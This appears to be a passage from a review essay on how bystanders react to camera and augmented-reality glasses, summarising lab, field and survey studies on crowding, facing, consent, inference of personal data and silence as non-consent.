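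The difference in gestures is weaker evidence than it appears. Only three of the seven participants used public transport, and the statistical test treated their 17 rides and the group's 39 walks as if each came from a separate person. Participants who walked energetically also reported more false detections, which may have inflated the walking figure. The interviews are more convincing, and in them one participant thought the underground was the worst place because the confined space made the gestures noticeable.

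The same logic probably applies to the bystander. A pedestrian passes through the view of camera glasses in a moment, but a bus passenger sitting opposite the wearer may stay in view for the whole journey. A bus with few passengers could therefore provoke more objections than a packed street.

In *Working in Extended Reality in the Wild* (2024), Pavanatto, Biener and colleagues had 20 students work for half an hour in an augmented-reality headset, in places chosen to differ in how busy they were. Five sat in a quiet library, five in a café, five outdoors and five in a noisy dining hall. Thirteen agreed at least partly that the number of people around did not distract them or affect their work. Some were bothered more by how close people were. One student did not generally mind being looked at but added, "If they were close and staring at me, that'd be really awkward". Four tended to be distracted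 by people moving in the background, especially close by.

Pavanatto and colleagues chose the four places for variety, not to compare them, and a comparison would have been difficult with five students in each place. They also did not measure what bystanders thought in this part of their work, including the students who filled the dining hall.

### Judging oneself and judging others

Most of these ratings come from users or from people imagining themselves as users, and bystanders might rate the same actions differently. Alallah and colleagues tested this in a busy university space. One group of 24 people operated smart glasses by moving their heads, gesturing, speaking, touching a touchpad or sliding a finger over a ring, while a separate group of 16 watched a researcher do the same. Both groups then rated how comfortable they would be doing or seeing each action in five places and in front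 of five audiences.

Users and observers did not differ significantly in their comfort with the three conspicuous methods. With the ring and the touchpad, however, users were more comfortable than observers, with medium to large effects. Alallah and colleagues suggest that a movement that feels almost invisible to the person making it may look only somewhat subtle to others. Observers still preferred the ring to head movements, so discretion helped with both groups, though less with observers than with users.

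The observers already knew that the person was controlling a pair of glasses. An ordinary bystander sees only somebody rubbing a finger and staring ahead, and may find that stranger than a voice command, which at least lets bystanders tell what the person is doing.

This experiment also covered five places, including a pavement, a shopping mall and public transport, and five audiences, ranging from strangers to nobody. Alallah and colleagues were interested in the two perspectives, so they averaged the ratings across places and audiences and left the effect of each place and audience to future work.

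Medeiros and colleagues, by contrast, found no overall difference between the two roles. Foot tapping was the only exception, as people were more comfortable doing it than watching it. The study's design may explain why its result differs from the earlier one. Each of the 131 respondents rated both roles in one sitting, and someone who has just approved of their own gesture is unlikely to condemn it in another passenger. Alallah and colleagues' groups were small, but no one in them had to rate both roles.

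Agreement between wearers and bystanders about gestures would not show that they agree about cameras. When a gesture goes wrong, the wearer is embarrassed and the bystander is at worst annoyed. Recording is worse for the bystander than for the wearer, so their views should differ more about recording than about gestures.

### Density as a variable

A search found no experiments that vary crowd density and measure how far bystanders tolerate recording, though there may be one that the work described here does not mention. The questionnaire in *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of camera glasses, asks bystanders to rate their privacy concern in a series of scenarios and say whether they would do nothing, avoid the camera, show discomfort or tell the wearer to stop. The answers could distinguish people who mind being recorded from people who would object, but the scenarios differ in kind, not in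 how crowded they are. *Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind* did not vary the number of people either, though the sighted people in the study tended to be uncomfortable about recording.

Andrés Lucero and Akos Vetek compared a calm street with a busy one. According to Biener and colleagues, participants walked along both while wearing glasses that displayed notifications. Alallah and colleagues report that most wearers felt self-conscious and that onlookers were confused or curious. Those are reactions to an odd-looking device, and they do not show whether people on either street would have accepted a camera.

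The available evidence suggests that acceptance depends more on whether people face each other, how close they are and whether they expect to interact than on how many are present. The evidence is strongest for facing, because Medeiros and colleagues changed the seating and kept the wearer and the actions the same. The evidence for expected interaction comes from one set of photographs and the comments about them. Closeness clearly matters for safety when using a headset, but the low rating for seats that faced each other but were widely spaced shows that distance alone does not put people at ease. The evidence that the number of people matters comes mainly from Vergari and colleagues' four scenes, where it is confounded with the change of city. These findings concern how people feel about using or watching a device, and no study has directly tested how these factors affect acceptance of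 being recorded.

A crowd can still lower tolerance by bringing people closer together and putting more of them face to face. A survey that found less tolerance "in crowds" would not show which of these changes caused it.

Fixed seats would let researchers separate the effect of headcount from that of closeness. With someone wearing camera glasses in one seat of a carriage, they could fill the distant seats to raise the headcount without changing how close the nearest passengers sat. They could then move one passenger from a distant seat to the one opposite the wearer, which would change facing and closeness while keeping the headcount constant. To learn about tolerance of recording, they would need to ask passengers first whether they had noticed the camera and then whether they minded it. If the glasses had only appeared to record, the researchers could tell everyone so afterwards.

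Such an experiment would need many people. The ratings in Medeiros and colleagues' survey had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. At that spread, comparing two separate groups would take about 220 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 0.05 points, the size of the smallest effect of extra neighbours, would take about 14,000 in each. Biener and colleagues' 231 bystander responses would have been too few for either comparison.

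## Field studies of people who met a wearable camera

Field researchers can't control how full a place is or who sits where, but they can reach people who had not expected to meet a wearable camera. They can also ask about being recorded, which the experiments on headsets and gestures mostly left out. The main field studies were published before 2025, and only one of their devices, a prototype with face recognition, used AI to infer anything about the people in front of it. Bystanders rarely objected directly to the wearer, but when researchers in Seattle asked café customers what they thought, more than a third reacted negatively.

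### Mock camera glasses in Seattle cafés

For *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (2014), Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno took fake camera glasses into eight cafés in the spring and summer of 2013. One researcher sat down to work wearing a non-working head-mounted video viewer with a camera attached. The other, already seated, watched the room and later asked customers for an interview. A man and a woman took turns in the two roles. Over 12 sessions of 20 to 90 minutes, they interviewed 31 people, and four others refused.

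The interviewer first asked whether the customer had noticed the glasses, then what they had heard about such devices and whether they knew the glasses could record. Later, the interviewer asked how they felt about sitting near the wearer and whether they would want the wearer to ask permission. This order let the researchers find out what people had seen before telling them about a camera.

Eleven of the 31 had not particularly noticed the glasses. The share was probably higher among all the customers, because the researchers favoured people who had visibly reacted or were likely to have noticed, and avoided anyone absorbed in a laptop or a deep conversation. The glasses, a video viewer with a camera attached, probably also stood out more than current camera glasses do.

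Sixteen people were indifferent to being near such a device, 12 reacted negatively and one reacted positively. Six people expressed more than one kind of reaction, so these counts overlap and cover at most 23 people. Denning and colleagues treat all their counts as rough indications.

The people who saw no great change mostly compared the glasses with cameras they already knew. Ten thought recording with glasses was similar to recording with a phone, and several said they already expected cameras to film them in public. Not all of them liked this. A lawyer called the city's security cameras "a bit Big Brother" but thought society had accepted them.

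Eight people thought that the glasses differed from a phone. Sixteen, just over half of the sample, said that bystanders may not notice when glasses are recording. Eight also said that people would not expect glasses to record because camera glasses were still rare. Rarity matters less as more people buy them, but recording becomes harder to notice as the glasses come to look like ordinary spectacles.

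Seventeen people wanted the wearer to ask before recording them. Seven did not want this or did not care, and the other seven gave no clear answer. Only 12 had reacted negatively to the device, so at least five of those who wanted to be asked had not. Some thought asking everyone would be impractical, and others felt powerless to get what they wanted.

For many people, the answer depended on whether they would be the focus of the recording. This supports the idea that people worry less when they are one face among many, since most customers in a full café would be in the background of any video. It also suggests that the person the wearer is looking at may want to be asked as much as they would without a crowd, while people in the background do not much care.

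### What made recording more or less acceptable

The café customers brought up place most often. They mainly contrasted public places with private ones, and hardly mentioned whether a place was full or empty. They ruled out bathrooms, bedrooms and other people's homes, along with places that already restrict cameras, such as theatres, locker rooms and some bars. This is close to what contextual integrity predicts, because the limits they described depend on the setting.

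What bystanders were doing also mattered. One woman did not want a wearer looking over her shoulder at a cash machine. Most examples concerned reputation. A 23-year-old, for instance, would not want people who had not been there to see a video of him being drunk and sick on a friend.

Other people worried about who might see the footage. A foster mother feared that it could identify the children in her care, and a woman in social services feared that violent former partners could use it to trace their victims. An ordinary picture of someone drinking coffee would be enough to do either, even if it showed nothing embarrassing.

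A few people would object only if the wearer disturbed them or got "up in their space", as the lawyer put it. Crowding worsens this problem more directly than any other the customers mentioned.

### How bystanders judge the wearer

The café customers also decided whether they minded a camera by looking at the person wearing it. A retired marine biologist described looking the wearer over and not minding the camera if the wearer looked like an average man and not "like a pervert". Others said the wearer's gender affected how they saw the device.

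A bystander usually cannot see whether the camera is on, what it has captured or where the footage will go, so they guess at the wearer's motive from how the wearer looks and behaves. A wearer who keeps turning towards one table seems more threatening than one who is reading a menu.

Bystanders also guess whom the wearer works for, since that affects what might happen to the recording. In Seattle, a graduate student trusted a private individual more than the government or a large company, but an IT manager was more worried about individuals because they are not held to the same moral and ethical standards as the police.

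Finally, bystanders can talk to the wearer. A dance student said that she would approach the wearer if the recording bothered her. A bystander who believes this would work can wait to see whether the recording becomes a problem before objecting.

The method is unreliable, because a person's looks reveal little about their motives and nothing about the device's settings. It also assumes that the wearer controls the recording. The graduate student was choosing between trusting individuals and trusting companies, but when an individual's glasses send video to a company's servers, bystanders have to trust both. Even so, seeing the wearer gives bystanders some basis for judging the risk. If nobody is wearing the camera, they have no face to read and often nobody to approach.

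Bystanders also need time and a clear view to judge a wearer. A passenger sitting opposite has plenty of both, but may have no way to act on that judgment. A pedestrian in a moving crowd may have neither, and would have to rely on their general attitude to cameras.

### A week with a camera around the neck

Wearers report calmer reactions from bystanders than the café interviews do. In *Privacy Behaviors of Lifeloggers using Wearable Cameras*, Hoyle, Templeman and colleagues (2014) asked 36 students at Indiana University to lifelog, or automatically record their daily lives, for a week. Each student wore a smartphone on a bright red lanyard, with a sticker to notify bystanders that it was taking photos for a university study. The phone took a picture every five minutes.

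No student reported a conflict with a bystander, and 26 reported positive interest. Twenty-four said nobody had asked them to pause or stop recording. Half of the requests to the others came in class or at work. Some friends posed for the camera. Strangers sometimes stared but rarely asked about it, and one student got many questions from friends in private but none in public.

Bystanders could mind the camera without starting a conflict. One student's roommate was uncomfortable with it and avoided the student for the rest of the study. Hoyle and colleagues heard about bystanders only from the wearers, so any discomfort the wearers did not notice went unreported.

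The study's rules also removed many likely causes of trouble. Students could not wear the camera in dormitory rooms without the consent of those present, at work without the employer's permission, or anywhere that banned photography. The café customers in Seattle had ruled out some of the same places. The sticker helped too, because it gave bystanders a respectable explanation of who was recording and why.

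A camera that takes one picture every five minutes exposes strangers much less than continuous video does. A pedestrian who is in view for five seconds has a 1 in 60 chance of being photographed, while a passenger who sits opposite the wearer for twenty minutes will be in about four pictures.

Two-thirds of the students reported no requests to stop, which suggests that people seldom speak up. If 100 people noticed each student's camera during the week and acted independently, each person's chance of making a request would have to be only about 0.4% to produce that result. If it were 5%, the figure used earlier to illustrate the chance of an objection, fewer than one student in 100 would have had no requests. The true rate among strangers was probably lower still, because many of the requests came from classrooms and workplaces.

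Three years later, *Logging you, Logging me* (Price, Stuart and colleagues, 2017) adapted the study for 26 students at the University of Exeter in England, who took part for about five days in groups of friends or housemates. The researchers wanted the camera to attract questions, so they used a red plastic box worn around the neck, with a light that flashed occasionally and a label saying that photography was in progress.

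The camera attracted very few reactions from strangers. One student said that strangers in a pub leaned in to read the label but did not comment, and another said that only one stranger, a cashier, asked about the camera. Seven students reported requests to delete pictures, all from friends or flatmates. Price and colleagues conclude that bystanders reacted less than bystanders in the Indiana study had, even though this camera was more obvious.

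The requests are weak evidence of a decline, because the two figures are close and measure different requests. One is 27% (7 of 26 students), and the other is the share of students in Indiana who had been asked to stop recording, which was at most 33% (12 of 36). Strangers' lack of interest is the more consistent result, since it appeared in both countries.

Price and colleagues suggest that the public may have become less concerned about lifelogging, that strangers may not have known what the device was, or that they may not have felt comfortable asking. Some of the students' stories support the last two explanations. When one student's camera was missing its label, people took it for a heart monitor. In earlier work, the researchers had heard of bystanders who assumed a lifelogging camera was a medical or disability aid and did not ask about it. Another student learned from a flatmate that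 someone in their house "felt weird about it" but had never told the student.

At least five students noticed that someone was uncomfortable even though the person had not asked them to delete anything. Three of them deleted the pictures and two did not. One student who kept pictures reasoned that only the researchers would see them. In these cases, whether the pictures were deleted depended on how the wearer interpreted the lack of a request.

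The Exeter students also commented on busy places. One was not worried about strangers in the background of pictures from the gym or the library because there were "1000 people" and "a lot of faces". Another felt uncomfortable wearing the camera on the London Underground, as one of the commuters in the earlier gesture study had. One group felt less conspicuous when they wore their cameras together, though this drew more stares. These are all the wearers' feelings. Nobody asked the people in the gym, who might have disagreed that being one of a thousand made the picture harmless.

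### People who would rather be asked but do not ask

In *Encountering SenseCam*, Nguyen, Marcu and colleagues (2009) studied how bystanders responded to the idea of being recorded in everyday situations by SenseCam, a wearable camera developed by Microsoft. They conducted the study at two locations in North America and two in Europe.

They used a paratype, a technique that Iachello, Truong and colleagues (2006) had developed to survey people in real situations about new technology. As Denning and colleagues describe it, volunteers stand in for the researchers and hand short questionnaires to people they have just dealt with, who return them by post. The answers therefore concern a recent, real encounter. But these respondents are not typical of a crowd, where most bystanders never speak to the wearer.

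People told Nguyen and colleagues that they would tolerate SenseCam for particular purposes. They would typically prefer the wearer to tell them about the recording, get their consent, and ask again before sharing it. But the researchers thought people were unlikely to act on these preferences, for example by requesting a deletion. This matches the combined results from Seattle, where most people with a clear opinion wanted to be asked, and from the two campuses, where strangers hardly spoke to the wearers.

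Denning and colleagues point out that the SenseCam researchers presented the camera mainly as an aid for people with poor memory or eyesight. That purpose may have made bystanders more tolerant than they would have been of someone recording for fun.

### Bystanders in an atrium

Regenbrecht, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *To See and Be Seen*, brought wearers and bystanders together in a New Zealand university business school's atrium, which had a busy café. They randomly assigned 54 recruits, 28 to wear augmented-reality sunglasses and 26 to watch. For about 15 minutes the wearers looked for posters on which the glasses displayed extra text. Everyone also wore a card describing a fictional person, and the glasses added invented details about that person, such as how often they blinked.

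The bystanders rated the glasses on eight statements like those in Schwind and colleagues' study of headsets. They tended to find the wearers awkward to look at and thought the wearers would distract them at a bus stop. But they considered the glasses appropriate in the atrium and not rude, and were neither comfortable nor uncomfortable watching.

Their objections were clearer in the group discussions afterwards. Both wearers and bystanders disliked that wearers could see information bystanders could not. One wearer felt uneasy reading details about people who did not know he had them. One bystander disliked wearers looking at her card instead of her face. None of the eight statements covered unequal access to information, so the ratings alone would have made the reaction seem milder.

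Some participants expected manners to develop around the glasses, as they had with smartphones. Others were resigned, and one said that "you wouldn't have a say in it". The wearers' ratings showed little concern about privacy, but Regenbrecht and colleagues were unsure whether this meant that people had given up on privacy or felt safe in an experiment.

The study took place in a real café, but the bystanders were volunteers whom the researchers had told to observe the wearers. It therefore cannot show how many people in a busy atrium would have noticed the glasses on their own. By giving wearers hidden information to find, the researchers also created much of the inequality that participants complained about. Commercial camera glasses create a similar inequality if they give the wearer information about a stranger, but not if they only play music.

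### Meeting the device or watching it on a screen

Field studies are expensive, so it matters whether people who meet a device judge it differently from people who see it in a video. *Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind* compares the answers of 40 sighted people who met a blind person wearing camera glasses with those of 90 people who had watched a similar encounter online. The 40 walked one at a time along a 20-metre corridor towards the wearer. They knew that a camera would record them there, but not that the other person would be wearing one.

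The people in the corridor were more accepting than the online group of the glasses using an image once to detect someone and then not keeping it. On a scale from −3 to 3, their acceptance averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all online participants, including those who saw a more visible camera. They were also happier for the glasses to detect their presence and distance, but more opposed to the glasses recognising them by name for a user they did not know.

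Meeting the device widened the gap between a use people welcomed and one they did not, but it did not make them more or less tolerant overall. Discomfort with recording was somewhat higher in person (1.0 versus 0.3), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The encounter itself may be part of the explanation. The blind participants were told to ask people they met for the nearest office number, so the sighted participants could see what the glasses were for and who was using them. The sighted participants were also younger than the online participants, averaging 25 years old compared with 36, and came from a university campus. The researchers found similar trends when they compared the corridor group only with online participants who had degrees, but they do not rule out other differences. The encounters also took place in a corridor with one passer-by at a time, which is very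 different from a crowd.

*Comparing Methods to Study Social Acceptance of Smart Glasses* (Menon, Nagda and colleagues, 2023) compared four ways of showing people glasses: on a phone, on a laptop, on a big screen and in a live demonstration. The study involved 48 people, three models of smart glasses and a pair of ordinary prescription glasses. The researchers had expected the live demonstration to be the most sensitive method, but it was not.

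Researchers comparing several designs may therefore learn as much about which one people prefer from a video as from a live demonstration. The study does not establish that a video shows how people would react to a stranger's camera, because it examined how wearing the glasses affects people's impressions. Even a live demonstration does not put anyone in the position of a commuter who suspects that a stranger is recording.

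### What silence can mean

Over half of the people interviewed in Seattle wanted a wearer to ask before recording them. In Exeter, no stranger asked a student to delete a picture. The cities, cameras and questions were different, but a gap that large suggests that bystanders often stay silent without consenting.

| Possible meaning | What a researcher needs to find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Whether the person noticed the device, understood it and still did not mind | Café customers who saw the glasses as no different from a phone |
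| Not noticing or not understanding | Whether the person saw the device and knew that it could record | The 11 café customers who had not noted the glasses; people who saw a heart monitor |
| Politeness | Whether the person minded but held back | The housemate in Exeter who never told the wearer |
| Resignation | Whether the person would object if they thought it would help | The atrium participant who expected to have no say |

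Wearers' reports cannot separate these four meanings, because they all look the same to the person with the camera. The discussions in the atrium study can distinguish resignation from acceptance, but everyone in that study knew about the glasses. The corridor study shows that acceptance can depend on knowing little. One participant strongly agreed that anyone should be free to use such glasses, then moderately disagreed after watching a video of what they could detect.

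The café interviews come closest to distinguishing the meanings. Their first question identifies people who did not notice the glasses, and the next few identify those who did not know the glasses could record. Later questions separate people who did not mind from those who would have liked to be asked. Some of the second group explained that they felt helpless or thought asking was impractical.

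Politeness is harder to detect in these interviews because the glasses were still in the café, and a considerate person may tone down a complaint about someone sitting a few tables away. The camera was also fake, so nobody had to decide what to do about a real recording. Researchers could learn more by noting what each customer did before the interview, such as turning away or moving to another table, and comparing it with what that customer said afterwards. A customer who stayed put but later admitted to minding would clearly have kept quiet without accepting the camera.

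## Studies of what the device records, infers and is for

In most of the field studies, bystanders were reacting to cameras that only took pictures. Software can now identify a person in a picture or estimate their mood, and the glasses look the same to a bystander either way. Doing this to strangers without asking them would be hard to justify, so researchers have mostly described these uses in surveys or simulated them with volunteers.

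### One camera, many uses

In *Privacy-Enhancing Technology and Everyday Augmented Reality*, O'Hagan, Saeghe and colleagues (2022) asked 102 people about eleven things that augmented-reality glasses might do near them. Two were using the camera and using the microphone. The others included identifying people, working out their age, race or sexuality, reading their emotions, measuring their pulse from a distance and making a 3D model of their body.

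About three-quarters of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about a stranger doing any of these last five things. Glasses that sharpen the wearer's hearing or sight caused about as much concern. But respondents were largely neutral or unconcerned about a stranger using the glasses to change how they looked to the wearer, as a phone filter does, or to block them from view. O'Hagan and colleagues think people may be used to filters and may accept alterations that do not involve personal data.

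Most of these uses rely on the same camera, so people's opinion of camera glasses depends on what they think the software does. Over half of respondents were unaware that headsets might read emotions or measure bodily signals, even though the researchers had recruited mainly through online groups interested in virtual and augmented reality. The general public probably knows less. Most people who rate a photograph of someone wearing a headset are therefore probably judging how it looks, or at most its camera, and not what software could infer from the footage.

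These results also complicate the use of contextual integrity, a theory in which the acceptability of an information flow depends partly on the type of information. If the information is the camera image, reading someone's emotions and changing their hairstyle on a display involve the same type. The theory can explain why people's concern about the two uses differs only if the inferred emotion counts as new information with its own norms.

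The wearer's relationship to the bystander mattered as well. For each use, respondents chose whether the glasses should include them by default or leave them out by default. When the wearer was a stranger, more than 80% wanted the glasses to leave them out of body capture, emotion reading and the measurement of bodily signals. When the wearer was a friend, nearly 70% would let the glasses alter their appearance by default. (One sentence in the results describes people as stricter with closer friends, but the paper's summary and the comments point the other way.)

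There was no significant interaction between relationship and use, so being a friend made the wearer more acceptable by a similar amount whatever the glasses were doing. Friendship did not make every use acceptable, and one respondent would be "pretty horrified" to find a friend using such features. The wearer's relationship to bystanders matters in crowds because nearly everyone on a busy platform is a stranger to the wearer, while guests at an equally crowded party have more reason to trust one another.

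Some respondents doubted that the inferences would be correct, and one called them "high tech phrenology". The glasses could be just as intrusive when their inferences are wrong. If software wrongly labels a passenger as angry, the wearer may treat that passenger differently, and the passenger has no way of knowing why.

About half the respondents also found the more worrying uses worse on a headset than on a phone. Those who explained why said a person holding up a phone is easier to notice.

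### Personal details on display

In *Consent in the Age of AR*, Rixen, Colley and colleagues (2022) studied how people feel when a stranger can see facts about them while looking at them.

The researchers asked 148 people in the United States to imagine either looking at a stranger's personal information or being that stranger. Some pictured a social-media feed on a phone, and others pictured augmented-reality glasses showing the information from a few yards away. Participants rated their comfort with 17 kinds of information, from a first name to mental health, once as if the person had disclosed it and once as if it came from elsewhere, such as a software guess.

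On a seven-point scale, comfort was 0.68 points lower with glasses than with a phone, and about one point lower for the person whose information was shown than for the person viewing it. The source of the information made the largest difference, with comfort 1.37 points lower when the person had not disclosed it. Inference therefore seems to bother people more than the device that displays the result.

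Almost all the people who imagined the glasses wanted to give permission each time someone viewed information about them. Their average agreement was 6.5 out of 7, compared with 5.46 among those who imagined a phone. But when asked whether they would use the feature themselves, the glasses group averaged 4.1, close to neutral. Presumably, some of the people who would insist on permission would still be tempted to view information about others if they wore the glasses.

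In this scenario, both people used the same social-media application. Rixen and colleagues chose this setup partly so that respondents would not worry about whether the display was legal. Someone who had never joined such a service might be even less comfortable.

In *Don't look at me like that*, Perera, Regenbrecht and colleagues had 50 participants, nearly all students, put on augmented-reality glasses and hold conversations of three or four minutes in pairs. The glasses appeared to recognise the other person, but they only detected a face and showed details the researchers had loaded beforehand.

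Participants had said in advance how much they wanted to share and to see. The options were a name alone, a name and occupation, or these plus hobbies, skills and home town. In one conversation, both partners saw only as much as the more reserved partner was willing to share. In the other two conversations, each saw as much as they had asked to see, whatever the partner preferred. In one of those two, the glasses also showed each person what kinds of information the partner could see.

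Questionnaires on trust, control and social acceptability showed no significant differences between the three conversations. This is weak evidence that how the conversations differed did not matter, because the trust and control questionnaires had low reliability. The acceptability questionnaire, the WEAR scale, is mostly about the wearer's image.

Participants objected more clearly in the interviews. One called unequal information "a power imbalance". Most thought that knowing what a partner could see was not enough, because they could not change it. Participants also distinguished between deciding to look someone up and having the glasses do it unprompted. Some wanted the glasses to identify only other wearers.

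That last suggestion would leave nearly everyone in a crowd today anonymous. The participants all wore glasses and had provided their own details, so they gave up less privacy than a commuter would.

### What the glasses are for

Bystanders also care why someone is wearing a device. In 2015, Marion Koelle, Matthias Kranz and Andreas Möller studied attitudes to data glasses with a focus group of seven people and 38 other participants. People felt uneasy when they could not tell what the glasses were for. They also assumed that head-worn displays are always recording, which gives bystanders more reason to wonder about the purpose.

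The clearest evidence on how a device's purpose affects acceptance comes from a large survey by Halley Profita and colleagues (2016), described in *Social Tensions with Head-Mounted Displays for Accessibility* (Goodman, Jain and colleagues, 2019). Respondents found a person's use of Google Glass more acceptable when the person had dark glasses and a white cane than when there was no sign of a disability. They were also more accepting if they learned that the person was using the device to find their way on public transport rather than to check email.

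The device was the same in each case, so the change in ratings came from what people knew about the wearer and the task. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise a disabled person. People who find a device acceptable may still refuse to give it personal information.

*Up to a Limit?* (Ahmed, Kapadia and colleagues, 2018) asked bystanders directly about sharing personal information. Two researchers, one visually impaired and one sighted, wore a Microsoft HoloLens, a conspicuous augmented-reality headset, in cafeterias, meeting rooms and work areas at two workplaces. A third researcher gave questionnaires to people who noticed the headset and seemed curious. The 62 respondents were more willing to share some kinds of personal information with a visually impaired colleague than with a sighted one. They said they would share more if they had better control over how the information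 spread.

Everyone in these workplaces was an employee or an approved visitor, so the result may not apply to strangers. As the corridor study suggested, a good purpose probably makes people more tolerant of the data that purpose obviously requires, such as how far away they are, than of other data, such as their names.

A device's purpose is also hard to communicate in a crowd. Bystanders can see a white cane from across a platform, but they can't see most reasons for wearing glasses. Goodman and colleagues point out that some disabled people do not want a device to draw attention to their disability, so signalling a good purpose can reduce the wearer's privacy. Glasses with a general AI assistant also have no single purpose to signal, since the wearer may ask for directions one minute and for a stranger's name the next.

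### Six scenes in China

For *Mind the Gap*, Xueyang Wang and colleagues compared wearers of camera glasses with bystanders. They surveyed 293 people as bystanders and 232 current or potential users as wearers, all in mainland China. Everyone first read an introduction to the glasses, with pictures, typical uses and an explanation of the recording light, and then considered six scenes that differed in place, company and purpose.

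Bystanders rated their concern about their own privacy from 1 to 7, and wearers rated their concern about affecting others' privacy. The last column shows how much higher the bystanders' average was.

| Scene | Who is there | What the wearer records | Difference in concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Travel companions | Scenery | 0.51 |
| Shopping mall | Strangers, in a crowded space | A shopping video | 0.72 |
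| Meeting room | Colleagues | The meeting, for personal minutes | Not significant |
| Hospital | Strangers | Directions and procedures | Not significant |
| Private party | Friends | The gathering | 0.79 |
| Gym | Strangers | A workout | 0.42 |

Bystanders were most concerned in the gym (5.46) and the hospital (5.26). Their concern averaged 5.07 across all scenes, compared with 4.59 for wearers. On average, wearers considered recording at least somewhat reasonable in every scene, with ratings ranging from 5.92 out of 7 on the street to 4.17 in the gym, just above the midpoint.

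Wearers' and bystanders' levels of concern differed most at the party, where everyone was a friend. Wearers may assume that friends will not mind, although the survey did not test this. In the hospital, where the reason for a visit can reveal something about a person's health, wearers were not significantly less concerned than bystanders.

The researchers also asked bystanders what they would do if they discovered someone was recording them. Respondents could choose several answers. The most common was avoiding the camera, at 52% to 80% depending on the scene. Between 26% and 51% would ask the wearer to stop, and 31% to 39% would ask for the footage to be deleted. Only 10% to 15% would do nothing, except in the meeting, where 35% would. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may find it harder to resist being recorded at work.

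The mall had the highest share of people who would avoid the camera, at 80%. This counts against the idea that people mind a camera less when they are one of many in the shot. The researchers suggest that people particularly expect to be anonymous in malls and gyms. If so, a crowd could make a camera less welcome, because a recording may take away the anonymity that people rely on the crowd to provide.

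But the survey had no empty mall for comparison, so it cannot show that the crowd caused the reaction. The scenes also differed in purpose. The wearer in the mall was making a shopping vlog, which people usually post online, while the wearer in the meeting only wanted personal notes.

A camera is also easier to avoid in a mall, where a shopper can turn into another aisle, than in a hospital, where someone waiting to see a doctor may have to stay put. Concern was higher in the gym and the hospital than in the mall, so the 80% probably reflects both how easy it is to leave and how much people mind the camera. This fits Altman's account of privacy as control over access.

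### What bystanders want and what wearers offer

Wang and colleagues asked bystanders how much they needed five kinds of information about a recording and five protections, and asked wearers how willing they were to provide each. Across all scenes, bystanders' needs significantly exceeded wearers' willingness on the sharing of footage and on consent before recording. In the gym, the difference was 1.04 points for sharing and 0.81 for prior consent.

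The groups did not differ significantly overall on whether wearers should disclose that AI would analyse the footage. Disclosing this takes a wearer little effort, but asking everyone in a gym for consent could make recording impossible.

The size of these differences is hard to interpret because bystanders rated "need" and wearers rated "willingness". A bystander who marks 6 and a wearer who marks 5 do not necessarily disagree. Comparisons between scenes are more reliable, and they show that the two groups' ratings differed more in the gym and the hospital than in familiar company.

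*Mind the Gap* found that wearers who knew camera glasses better were less concerned about other people's privacy. According to its results section, bystanders' concern stayed high at every level of familiarity, but the discussion section describes a gradual decline. In both accounts, the difference in concern between wearers and bystanders was greater among people who knew the glasses well.

The survey compared different people at one time, so it does not show that wearers stop worrying as they use the glasses. People who worry less may be more likely to buy a pair. The finding about bystanders is also uncertain at the upper end of the scale, because only 4.4% of them, about 13 people, had ever used camera glasses.

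Kaviani, Lyall and Koppel (2024) found a similar divide in *Exploring social perceptions of everyday smartglass use in Australia*, which surveyed 608 owners of smart glasses and 429 non-owners using the WEAR scale. Owners felt the glasses suited the image they wanted to have. Non-owners were more concerned about privacy, antisocial behaviour and possible harm.

Owners made up 59% of the sample, a far larger share than in an ordinary crowd. Averaging everyone's answers would therefore overstate how acceptable the glasses are to the people a wearer usually meets.

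### Why people say they would act but rarely do

In the Chinese survey, 65% to 90% of bystanders said they would do something about being recorded, depending on the scene. In the field studies, about half the café customers in Seattle were indifferent, and strangers rarely spoke to the student wearers in Indiana and Exeter.

Part of this difference arises because the 65% to 90% includes people who would only avoid the camera, and a wearer may never notice someone who changes aisle. The student wearers' reports are more comparable with the shares of people who would ask for something, which are lower.

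Even those shares do not fit the field reports. No stranger in the Exeter study asked for deletion. If just ten strangers had noticed the camera and understood it, and each had independently had a 31% chance of asking (the lowest figure in the survey), the chance of no requests would have been 0.69^10, or about 2%.

Many bystanders may have said nothing because they did not notice the device. Survey respondents answered as if they had discovered the recording, but many people near a real camera never do. If only 5% of bystanders discover a camera, and 40% of those ask the wearer to stop, then 2% of all bystanders will ask. Others see the camera but mistake it for something else, as some people did in Exeter.

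This cannot explain the indifference in Seattle, because customers there knew about the camera when they said how they felt. A better explanation is that the customers were judging someone sitting at a table with glasses that could record, while the survey respondents imagined someone who was definitely recording them, in one case for a vlog. The same person could reasonably be indifferent in the café and object in the mall.

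Hypothetical questions probably also overstate how many people would speak up, since asking a stranger to stop takes more courage than ticking that option in a survey. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have given answers that made them look good, and that people often express more concern about privacy than they act on. The corridor study suggests that people mainly exaggerate what they would do, since those who met the glasses in person were no less uncomfortable about recording than those who answered online. Surveys are therefore more useful for learning which uses people mind most than for predicting how many will confront a wearer.

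The gap could also reflect changes over time or differences between countries. Camera glasses were rare in Seattle in 2013, whereas 74% of bystanders in the Chinese survey knew someone who used smart glasses. No study has used the same questions in both countries or both periods. Country alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the mostly British and American respondents in O'Hagan and colleagues' survey were also worried, although they were asked about more invasive uses.

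Finally, surveys can create some of the concern they measure. By the end of O'Hagan and colleagues' survey, about 55% of respondents were more uncomfortable with everyday augmented-reality headsets than at the start. The researchers had just shown them a series of troubling uses, which may have encouraged them to look for dangers.

But many respondents had also learned something new. People who do not realise that glasses could identify them cannot object to it, so their calm in a café is weak evidence of how they would feel if they knew. If the public learns more about what the software can do, reactions in cafés and on trains may move closer to the survey answers, at least in how much people mind.

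## AI glasses and recorders in public use since 2025

Sales of camera glasses more than tripled in 2025, and in 2026 the public learned more about them, mostly from bad news. By August, newspapers were reporting covert filming, pubs and courts were banning the glasses, and some owners had stopped wearing them. But there are few reports of bystanders confronting a wearer, and no one seems to have counted how often it happens.

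### From Google Glass to seven million pairs

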